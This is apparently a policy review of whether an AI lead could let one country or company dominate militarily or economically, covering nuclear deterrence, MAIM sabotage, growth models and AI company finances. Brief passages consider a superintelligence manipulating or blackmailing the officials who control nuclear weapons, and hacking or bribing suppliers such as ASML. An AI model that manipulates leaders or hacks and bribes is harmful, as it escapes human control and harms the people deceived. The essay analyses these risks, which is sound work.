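Fearon mainly argues that if AI made a first strike more likely to succeed, the threatened country would respond by hiding its weapons better or building more of them. It wouldn't need AGI for most of this. The competition could be dangerous and expensive, but he expects it to restore the threat of retaliation.

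Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend $10 for every dollar the attacker spends. If AI cuts the cost of interceptors to $100,000 for the leader alone, the leader needs to spend only 10 cents. It could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build new weapons.

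His numbers don't quite support this. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring its price down to that of the missile, and the other side could still add decoys for less.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. He argues that production would get cheaper too, because it includes a lot of desk work and because small production runs make components expensive. That may be right, but materials, test sites and factory work would still cost money.

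His argument shows that countermeasures can fail if one side can keep paying for them and the other can't. That would require better AI and a large economic and industrial lead that lasts long enough to build everything needed.

Winter-Levy describes a race between AI creating a military advantage and other countries adapting to it. If AI is faster, a nuclear deterrent could be vulnerable for a time, and a fast takeoff would make this more likely. It also matters whether rivals can see what is happening. A country could secretly use better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, but rivals would see it fill the oceans with sensors or the sky with interceptors.

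Software alone would be quick and easy to hide, but it probably wouldn't be enough to find and destroy every weapon. The leader would also need hardware, which takes years to build, and rivals would notice it being built.

### Routes nobody has foreseen

The usual reply is that people can't foresee what a superintelligence would do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that asking whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Winter-Levy also acknowledges that AI might invent unforeseeable ways of finding submarines.

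Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI is assumed to have any power that physics permits, no defence can be good enough. Racing to build it wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't travel faster than light, and it couldn't predict which plan of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be too hard for any computer.

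Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, which is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of obstacles as complete. He concludes that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution," but his argument mostly shows that repeal is unlikely.

There may be no undiscovered route to military dominance. If there is one, the leader might not find it before its rivals caught up, and people might not trust it without a test. There may also be undiscovered defences, and the rivals would have their own AI to look for them. Even an ingenious plan would need hardware, unless it worked entirely through software or people.

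The possibility that an AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who give the orders may deserve the most attention, because this could make an arsenal useless without defeating the weapons, even if every submarine stayed hidden. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he thinks it's fanciful that AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever it wants. Manipulating a few officials would be much easier than persuading huge majorities.

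There is only a weak case that a lead of a few months in AI would give the leader military dominance over a nuclear power. The leader would have too little time to build what it needed and no way to be sure that it worked. Dominance becomes much more plausible if the leader gets years ahead in both AI and industry, or if superintelligence is extraordinarily good at controlling people.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

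Rivals might act before a lead in AI gave any country military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence unopposed, because rivals would be in danger whether or not the builder kept control of the AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed likely to succeed, and they think the prospect of sabotage would deter countries from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring ruinous retaliation.

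A rival would begin with espionage. It might then sabotage training covertly, so that the finished AI performed badly and the developer couldn't tell why. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first by hacking and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a developer could protect itself. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

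They consider MAIM the default situation already, but they don't think it will stay stable without effort. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. Sabotage is meant to give governments time to reach such agreements, not to hold back AI indefinitely.

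**Detection** is one difficulty, because a data centre, unlike a missile silo, is hard to judge from the outside. It looks much the same whether it is running a chatbot or automating AI research. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up progress there. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement without that cooperation. Inspections would help, but a developer that expected to win would have good reason to refuse them.

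**Thresholds** are another difficulty. Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, so a developer could keep advancing while staying just below whatever line its rivals had drawn. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one with no purely technical solution. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a developer with a large enough lead will already have trained very capable AI. However, the evidence of danger would be weakest early on.

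The rival must also be frightened enough to act. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* first examines the premise that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party would have fallen or China would no longer be a great power. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, points out that Chinese leaders might instead let the Americans develop superintelligence first, steal the research and try to make better use of it, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

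Escalation is the most serious problem. Under mutual assured destruction, a country that does nothing stays safe, and threats to retaliate are believable because they answer an attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country would have to strike first at a nuclear-armed rival that hadn't attacked anyone. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless research, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a bleaker view, in which each side rushes to launch an unsafe AGI before the other can.

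Leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. If Fearon is right, a country with secure nuclear forces has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres, because it would remain safe from conquest even if the rival built superintelligence first. But if its leaders don't believe this, they might start a war to prevent dominance that the rival could not have achieved. Making nuclear forces harder to disarm would reduce that danger, and a country could start without knowing how far ahead its rival's AI was.

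## Whether a lead could compound into economic dominance

A country that can't disarm its rivals might still leave them far behind economically. It could spend the extra income from better AI on more chips, which would let it use and improve its AI further. If this cycle ran faster than rivals could copy and invest, the country would have what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, defines such an advantage as a self-reinforcing lead, regardless of its size. A leader with only 10% more income than its rival qualifies if the gap keeps widening and nothing the rival can do in time will stop it, while a leader with ten times the income doesn't if the gap is closing. Sytsma doesn't claim that the advantage would be permanent, or that its holder could force other countries to obey.

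### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma's model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each of which can be one country or several. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is its advantage in chips, data centres and energy.

Better AI is worth using more widely, so a lead in technology widens the gap in deployment. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, which widens the technology gap. Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware, and that allows more deployment. The follower narrows these gaps by copying the leader's technology, adopting AI itself and building its own data centres. The leader begins 3 to 24 months ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. Once that head start fades, the gaps grow or close depending on whether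 the leader's advantages widen them faster than the follower narrows them.

The model measures a gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0.5 means the leader has about 1.65 times as much as the follower, and a gap of 1 means about 2.7 times. Each time the gap doubles, the ratio squares, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

If hardware is plentiful, four numbers settle the outcome:

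- λx is the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. At −0.2, it shrinks by about 20% a year as the follower catches up.
- λz is the same rate for the deployment gap.
- ρ is how much the technology gap adds to the deployment gap each year.
- β is how much the deployment gap adds to the technology gap each year.

(β and λ had other meanings in the growth equation for AI research.) When λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if left alone, the gaps still grow if

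βρ > λxλz

This is divergence without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma gives example values for several scenarios, including one in which AI progress hits a "scaling wall" and one with a "development flywheel", where using AI improves it very quickly:

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
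| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Result | the gap closes | the gap grows |

An example with a technology gap of 1 shows why the products matter. At the scaling wall, this gap can sustain a deployment gap of 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. That deployment gap adds 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, to the technology gap each year, while the follower's copying removes 0.25. With the flywheel, the same technology gap can sustain a deployment gap of 4.5, which adds about 4 a year, while copying removes 0.2.

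The flywheel values are extreme. With β at 0.9, a country that used AI 2.7 times as intensively as its rival would multiply its technology relative to the rival's by about 2.5 every year, from experience alone. But the gaps can grow at much lower values. If copying closes both gaps at 20% a year, they grow whenever β and ρ both exceed 0.2. Nobody has measured either number for AGI, so the model can show that a flywheel is possible but not that it is likely.

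### Scarce hardware

A leader may want to deploy more AI than its chips and power supply allow. The hardware gap then limits the deployment gap, and whether the gaps grow also depends on μ, how strongly higher income widens the hardware gap, and λh, the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. If investment responds quickly to income and the follower catches up strongly enough to close each gap on its own, the gaps grow when βμ > λx(λh + μ).

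Scarcity can reverse the outcome. In a scenario that Sytsma calls a "stable gap", βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the leader would pull away if it had plenty of hardware. With scarce hardware, the comparison is 0.01 against 0.015, and the gap slowly closes. In the flywheel scenario it is 0.09 against 0.02, so the leader still pulls away. Solving the equations for each case gives the long-run pace:

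| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | gap halves every 4 years | gap halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | gap doubles every 5 years | gap halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | gap doubles every year | gap doubles every 4½ years |

A hardware shortage slows the flywheel a lot, but it also protects the leader, because the follower needs hardware too and has less income to buy it with. Sytsma calls this a moat. In theory the gap does close, but it halves only every 32 years. Much of it would remain after 20 years, and a government might not notice in that time that it was closing.

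Slow investment has a milder effect. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't prevent it, because technology and deployment keep reinforcing each other.

### What happened in 4,000 runs

Since most of these numbers are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn evenly from wide ranges. The gap closed in about 20% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. For two blocs that start out equal to get that far apart in that time, one would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other.

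In the remaining runs, the gap counted as growing, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. Only about 1% of runs ended with a gap between fiftyfold and a hundredfold. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

Among the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that a technology gap makes itself grow. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone. In an online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

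He then tested policies the follower could use once the leader had five times its income. The more effective policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains. Its strong form prevented a hundredfold income gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented that gap in only 19% and 1% of these runs, respectively. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but even strong controls imposed early stopped only about a quarter of the intelligence explosions.

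A country with a fifth of the leader's income probably couldn't impose such controls alone. At present it is the leader, the United States, that restricts chip sales. A follower would need the support of the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and the model doesn't include those countries.

### Why these percentages aren't probabilities

The simulations can't be used to estimate how likely a decisive economic advantage is, because the results depend so heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were above zero and therefore self-reinforcing by assumption. Within his other ranges, any positive λx makes the gap grow eventually, even if copying and slow adoption work strongly against it.

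About 78% of Sytsma's runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives a positive λx only a 10% chance should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, well below the 51% average across all the runs.

The label "intelligence explosion" also covers very weak feedback. With a λx of 0.01, for example, the technology gap would take 69 years to double by itself.

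The upper limit of 0.50 a year comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts with software efficiency doubling every six months and supposes that automated research quadruples that pace. He then assumes that half of the gain matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the lead survives imitation, though both fractions are guesses.

Sytsma also uses the result as λx, which is a problem because the calculation gives the amount by which a leader would pull ahead each year, whereas λx is multiplied by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1. A technology gap that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5 a year reaches 11 after 20 years. With a λx of 0.5 and no other forces, the same gap passes 20,000 in that time. These gaps are logarithms, so both would be enormous as ratios, but only the second has the runaway feedback that Sytsma is trying to measure.

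The 12% figure for late controls has a similar weakness. The strong version of the policy lowers λx by only 0.06, in a range that extends to 0.50, so the model's assumptions nearly guarantee that most intelligence explosions survive it. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would have looked more effective. The more useful, qualitative result is that restricting chips and markets can stop a lead that depends on investment but does little against one that comes from AI improving itself.

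### What the model assumes about work and catching up

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a country can always produce more by running more AI. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and concludes that a decisive advantage remains possible, though it would build up more slowly while people still do much of the work. His reasoning holds if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is above 1. The appendix doesn't cover an elasticity below 1, which is the case a sceptic would care about most. Human work would then become the bottleneck, and a leader with a hundred times as much AI could be only slightly richer.

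The model also keeps λx and its other parameters constant for 20 years. But a follower might copy more as the gap grows, because it would have more to gain. Sytsma accepts that this would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The leader might also reach the limits of what its technology can do.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead assumes that diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, on top of the follower's own research. If the leader's research gains one unit a month on the follower's and diffusion closes 5% of the gap each month, the gap stops growing at 20 units, because 5% of 20 is one unit. Diffusion at a fixed rate can therefore contain a steady advantage, but not one that grows faster than the follower catches up.

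How fast followers catch up may also depend on politics. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models that speed as depending on factors such as openness to trade, foreign investment and a country's ability to absorb new technology. In that model, a follower that could no longer buy the leader's AI would fall further behind, even if its researchers were just as good as before.

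Sytsma's two blocs do not trade goods or services and have no allies to recruit. Trade or alliances could shift the result in either direction. A follower could import the leader's AI and become richer, but it might then have less reason to develop its own. Third countries could join the leader for access to its technology, or join the follower because they feared domination.

The country with the best models might not be the one that gains the largest economic lead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and finds that once AI agents can produce on their own, growth depends mainly on how many agents there are and how capable they are. China could then narrow the gap in output, and under some conditions overtake the United States. This assumes that China can get enough chips to run the agents. The finding fits a point in Sytsma's summary,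 that a country could gain a decisive advantage through deployment and infrastructure without developing the best model.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument for economic dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow by the same percentage every year keep the same relative size. After AGI, though, a country could use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output, which could then be used to build more of them. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew.

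Under those conditions, an economic lead becomes more valuable in the same way as a lead in AI research. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, one that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later follow the same accelerating path and reach the point where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large as its rival and produces over 99% of their combined output.

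Davidson calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack the leader to stop it.

For the argument to work against the whole world, a country or bloc would have to:

- produce more than half of world output before the others caught up
- accept lower output for a while
- stop its technology from spreading.

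The first condition arises because countries that trade can grow as one economy. If everyone gets AGI at once, the 75% of the world economy outside the United States could therefore outgrow the American 25%. Only a country with more than half of the world economy could stop trading with everyone else without falling behind.

Forethought argues that one country could come to produce most of the world's output, based on a comparison with Britain, whose share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 73% of the total. The same relative growth would give China two-thirds of world output.

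Britain's rise is a weak precedent for one country dominating the world economy. It took four centuries and still left Britain far short of half of world output, and other countries copied its technology. It is easier to imagine a coalition holding a majority. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, though they would fall below half without Australia.

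### Suppliers, factories and raw materials

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what they know. Davidson argues that a leader could reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate a deal that kept its lead. If the economy were doubling every year, a few months of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice.

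A short lead weakens that threat. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson himself pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer. ASML might demand so much of the profit that the leader never outgrew anyone. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by buying the company, hacking it, bribing its employees or paying its suppliers more. Davidson doubted that hacking would get everything, because some of the knowledge is only in people's heads, and thought replacing ASML's machines would still take months.

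Raw materials are spread around the world, as are most factories and workers. Kokotajlo thinks this gives other countries less power than ASML has, since the many sellers of raw materials would struggle to coordinate. They could still try an embargo, but its success would depend on how much material and industry a country needs to start a self-sustaining robot economy, which neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo estimates.

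The time it takes to build things may be the tightest physical limit. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital (its factories, machines and buildings) at about $400 trillion, and guesses that after AGI it could double in about a year. Suppose the United States owns a quarter of it and starts this growth seven months before anyone else, about the recent lead of American AI models over Chinese ones. If everyone else's capital stayed constant, America's would grow from $100 trillion to $150 trillion, or a third of the new total. To overtake the rest of the world in those seven months, American capital would have to double every four and a half months.

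A company would find this even harder. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. To finish with $512 trillion, it would need to double its capital every month. He later decided that this period should start when the software intelligence explosion ends. AI would be better at designing robots by then, which made very fast doubling seem more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it.

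### Would rivals copy in time?

Davidson regards diffusion as the best objection to his argument. Copying foreign technology is one reason Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Physical products are especially hard to keep secret, because a rival can buy one robot and take it apart.

The leading country's companies would also spread its technology. They would earn a lot by selling AI to countries with factories and workers, so American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German plants. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, and the German government could tax the output. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer, at least for a time. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by a coalition extending today's chip controls against authoritarian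 countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it.

Kokotajlo expects technology to diffuse far too slowly for followers to keep up. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then the product would be obsolete. Davidson at first replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, but he was imagining followers with good AI of their own, while Kokotajlo meant a case where only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson then conceded that a follower six months behind in a very fast software explosion might well be unable to copy quickly enough.

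Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether followers could then catch up. Davidson thinks software progress could level off while factories are still multiplying, which would give followers equally good AI and perhaps years to catch up. Kokotajlo expects software progress and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader has most of the world's useful industry before its six-month lead ends. Davidson's one-year doubling time for industry supports his view. Kokotajlo's view requires industry to grow several times faster, which he thinks superintelligence could achieve, perhaps with tiny self-copying machines. He gives the self-copying machines a chance of more than 5% but less than half.

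Members of a coalition might also fear that their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 people in a group of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought's essay suggests that a shared ideology or binding promises enforced by AI could hold a coalition together. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

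Space could make an advantage much larger, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of it, and its relative lead would not grow. Its share would rise only if being first let it claim more, and Davidson leaves open whether that would happen.

Even a country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's might not be able to dominate nuclear-armed rivals. Winter-Levy raised this objection in a reply, which Davidson posted on LessWrong, and Davidson admitted that his essay had overlooked it. He answered that a country so far ahead economically would eventually develop the technology to disarm those rivals. It would at least have the industrial capacity and time to attempt this, which a short lead in AI doesn't provide.

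## Who captures the returns among companies

AI could make a country much richer without making any of its AI companies very profitable, because competition may pass most of the gains on to customers or suppliers. A company that hoped to outgrow the world economy, as in Davidson's example, would need to capture enough of these gains to buy its first trillion dollars of factories and machines.

People who call AI a winner-take-all market may mean that only a few companies can make the best models, that those companies will earn high profits, or that one of them will lead permanently. Any of these can be true without the others. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, yet Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024. Nokia was very profitable in 2008, when it sold around 40% of the world's mobile phones, but by 2014 it had sold its phone business. *Artificial Intelligence*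 (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. A few efficient companies can win most of a market and still have to compete hard on price.

### Why there may be few producers

Large companies have a cost advantage in AI. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) distinguish the large fixed cost of pretraining a model, the smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each kind of work, and the low cost of running it. A developer with twice as many customers can spread the fixed costs over twice as much revenue, and can sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers.

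The fixed costs are also rising quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a frontier model would cost nearly $4 billion to train in 2026. If the market stayed the same size, it could support fewer developers every year. But the market is growing too, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

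Until the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute and infrastructure costs. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times as high as a year earlier, while these costs were four times as high. According to the investment research site Sacra, the ratio of revenue to these costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, which means costs rose by nearly 80% in three months while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power.

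Newcomers also struggle to get chips and researchers. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a new company has to pay them extra to leave the market leaders. Enough money can overcome these problems, though. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding.

The biggest company could also pull ahead by learning from its users, which is the flywheel in Sytsma's model of countries. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which this feedback, if strong enough, turns competition among a few companies into a monopoly. However, Korinek and Vipra say that user data isn't the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company that is behind can benefit more from extra data than the leader if the returns to data diminish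 quickly enough.

AI also lacks most of the network effects that helped social networks become dominant. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but ChatGPT gets hardly more useful to one person when others use it.

The leader's use of its own AI in research may be the strongest force towards monopoly. Korinek and Vipra think it could eventually leave competitors far behind, but today several leading companies use strong AI in their research, so they may all speed up without any one pulling away.

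### Why prices may still fall

In Bertrand competition, the simplest model of how companies compete on price, two companies that sell identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to this in November 2024. Users were expected to prefer the top-ranked model's answers to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58% of the time.

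Prices for a given level of ability had already fallen sharply. Less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%, or about 78% a year, while also improving the model. Some of that drop came from better software and chips, so its size doesn't measure how much profit OpenAI lost to competition.

Business customers can often switch developers by changing a few lines of code, and many send easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one. Open-weight models, which are several months behind the best closed ones, limit what developers can charge for easier work. Companies with other sources of income may want models to be free. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising.

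Switching isn't always easy, though. Employees get used to one system, and their company may have connected it to internal files and tested it for months. Google and Microsoft have also built AI into office software that millions of people already use, which gives their models an advantage that has little to do with quality.

### An example with one rival

Suppose a company spends $10 billion to train a model that stays useful for a year, and running it costs $2 per task. Customers would want 10 billion tasks a year if tasks were free, and 1 billion fewer for every dollar added to the price.

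A sole supplier would earn the most by charging $6 per task. It would sell 4 billion tasks, make $4 on each, and have $6 billion left after paying for training.

Now suppose a rival releases an equally good model four months later. Each company can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls to about $2 and neither earns anything more towards its training costs. The leader has made only $5.3 billion by the time the rival arrives, so it loses $4.7 billion overall. It would have needed seven and a half months without a rival to break even.

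The leader might instead keep improving its model so that the rival never quite catches up. If customers value a task done by the rival's model at $1 less, the leader can charge up to $3 before they switch. It then sells 7 billion tasks but makes only $1 on each, and still loses money:

| Situation | Price per task | Earned above running costs | Profit after training | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
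| Sole supplier all year | $6 | $16 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| Equal rival after four months | $6, then about $2 | $5.3 billion | −$4.7 billion | $24 billion |
| Rival always slightly behind | $3 | $7 billion | −$3 billion | $24.5 billion |

The customers' gain is what the tasks are worth to them minus what they pay. That gain triples when the leader has a close rival, even though the leader's model is always at least as good as anyone else's.

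Real competition is less harsh than this, because models differ, customers take time to switch, and a rival may not have enough chips to serve everyone. A rival that expected such a price war might also decide not to spend $10 billion to enter the market. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years before the weaker companies failed and the survivors earned monopoly profits. AI could go the same way, but followers that can cheaply distil a leader's model have much less to lose by staying in the market.

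### What the accounts show

The two best-known developers have had very fast growth and little or no operating profit:

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | loss of $20.92 billion | audited, but leaked by an unnamed source |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | about $11.5 billion | profit of $0.97 billion | from its stock market filing, presumably unaudited |
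| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | loss of $0.57 billion | from its stock market filing, presumably unaudited |

The journalist Ed Zitron made the OpenAI figures public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. The Anthropic figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Quarterly accounts are usually unaudited, even in official filings.

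Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic did, so the loss is a poor measure of how its business is doing.

Anthropic took in far more than it spent on computing power, but it spent nearly all the difference on research, staff and finding customers. Its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose 26-fold in a year to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, about a fifth of its revenue. These results resemble the example of a leader that earns money on every task but not enough to pay for the next model. We would also expect them from a young company that could be profitable but prefers to grow, so the accounts can't show whether competition has permanently limited Anthropic's profits.

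Anthropic's growth since 2023 counts against the idea that the first company to win customers keeps them all. At the end of 2023, products powered by OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, had about 69% of the generative AI market. Anthropic was then too small to be listed separately in Korinek and Vipra's chart. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in more than OpenAI did in all of 2025.

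Investors nevertheless expect large profits. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. But investors are far from sure what it is worth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some lowered their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The shares then opened at a price that valued the company above $2 trillion.

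### Suppliers may earn more than developers

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is far more profitable than either developer. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*, its net income was $65.3 billion. That is almost four times Anthropic's revenue for nearly the same period.

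To see why scarce chips have this effect, suppose that in the worked example there are only enough chips for 5 billion tasks a year. Customers will then pay $5 a task however many developers compete, because at any lower price they would want more tasks than the chips can do. That leaves $3 a task above the running cost, or $15 billion a year. Developers who want a larger share of the market will bid for more chips, and the chip supplier can raise its prices until it gets most of that $15 billion.

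Cloud companies also take a large share of developers' spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, an amount larger than OpenAI's entire revenue. Microsoft had to spend much of this money on chips, buildings and electricity, so its profit was far smaller than the payment.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, so Anthropic must keep growing or use its investors' money.

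Suppliers therefore also depend on developers' success. Much of what Nvidia earns comes from developers and cloud companies spending in the hope of future profits, and it would sell fewer chips if those profits never came. Nvidia also competes with some of its biggest customers. Hyperscale customers, mostly the largest cloud companies, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips.

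Some suppliers are also shareholders. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares when it went public. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. If the developers become very profitable, these suppliers will get part of the profits too.

### What being first is usually worth

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three main sources of a pioneer's advantage: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and customers who find it costly or risky to switch. Korinek and Vipra find the first two among the leading AI developers, which have a technological lead and have secured computing power, data and talent. The third is weaker when customers buy answers through a simple software connection than when they have rebuilt their business around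 a particular system.

Lieberman and Montgomery also described advantages of coming later. Followers can copy the pioneer's discoveries, wait to see what customers want, and adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to an older one. AI followers have all of these advantages, and they can also train on the outputs of the leader's models. Companies tend to be first through skill or luck, so a pioneer's later success may have causes other than its early start.

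In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that innovating companies as a group keep as profit only a tiny fraction of what technological advances are worth to society. In an earlier version of the work, he estimated that share at about 2% for the American economy between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would have the same problem, because gold would be worth little more than lead once others could make it too.

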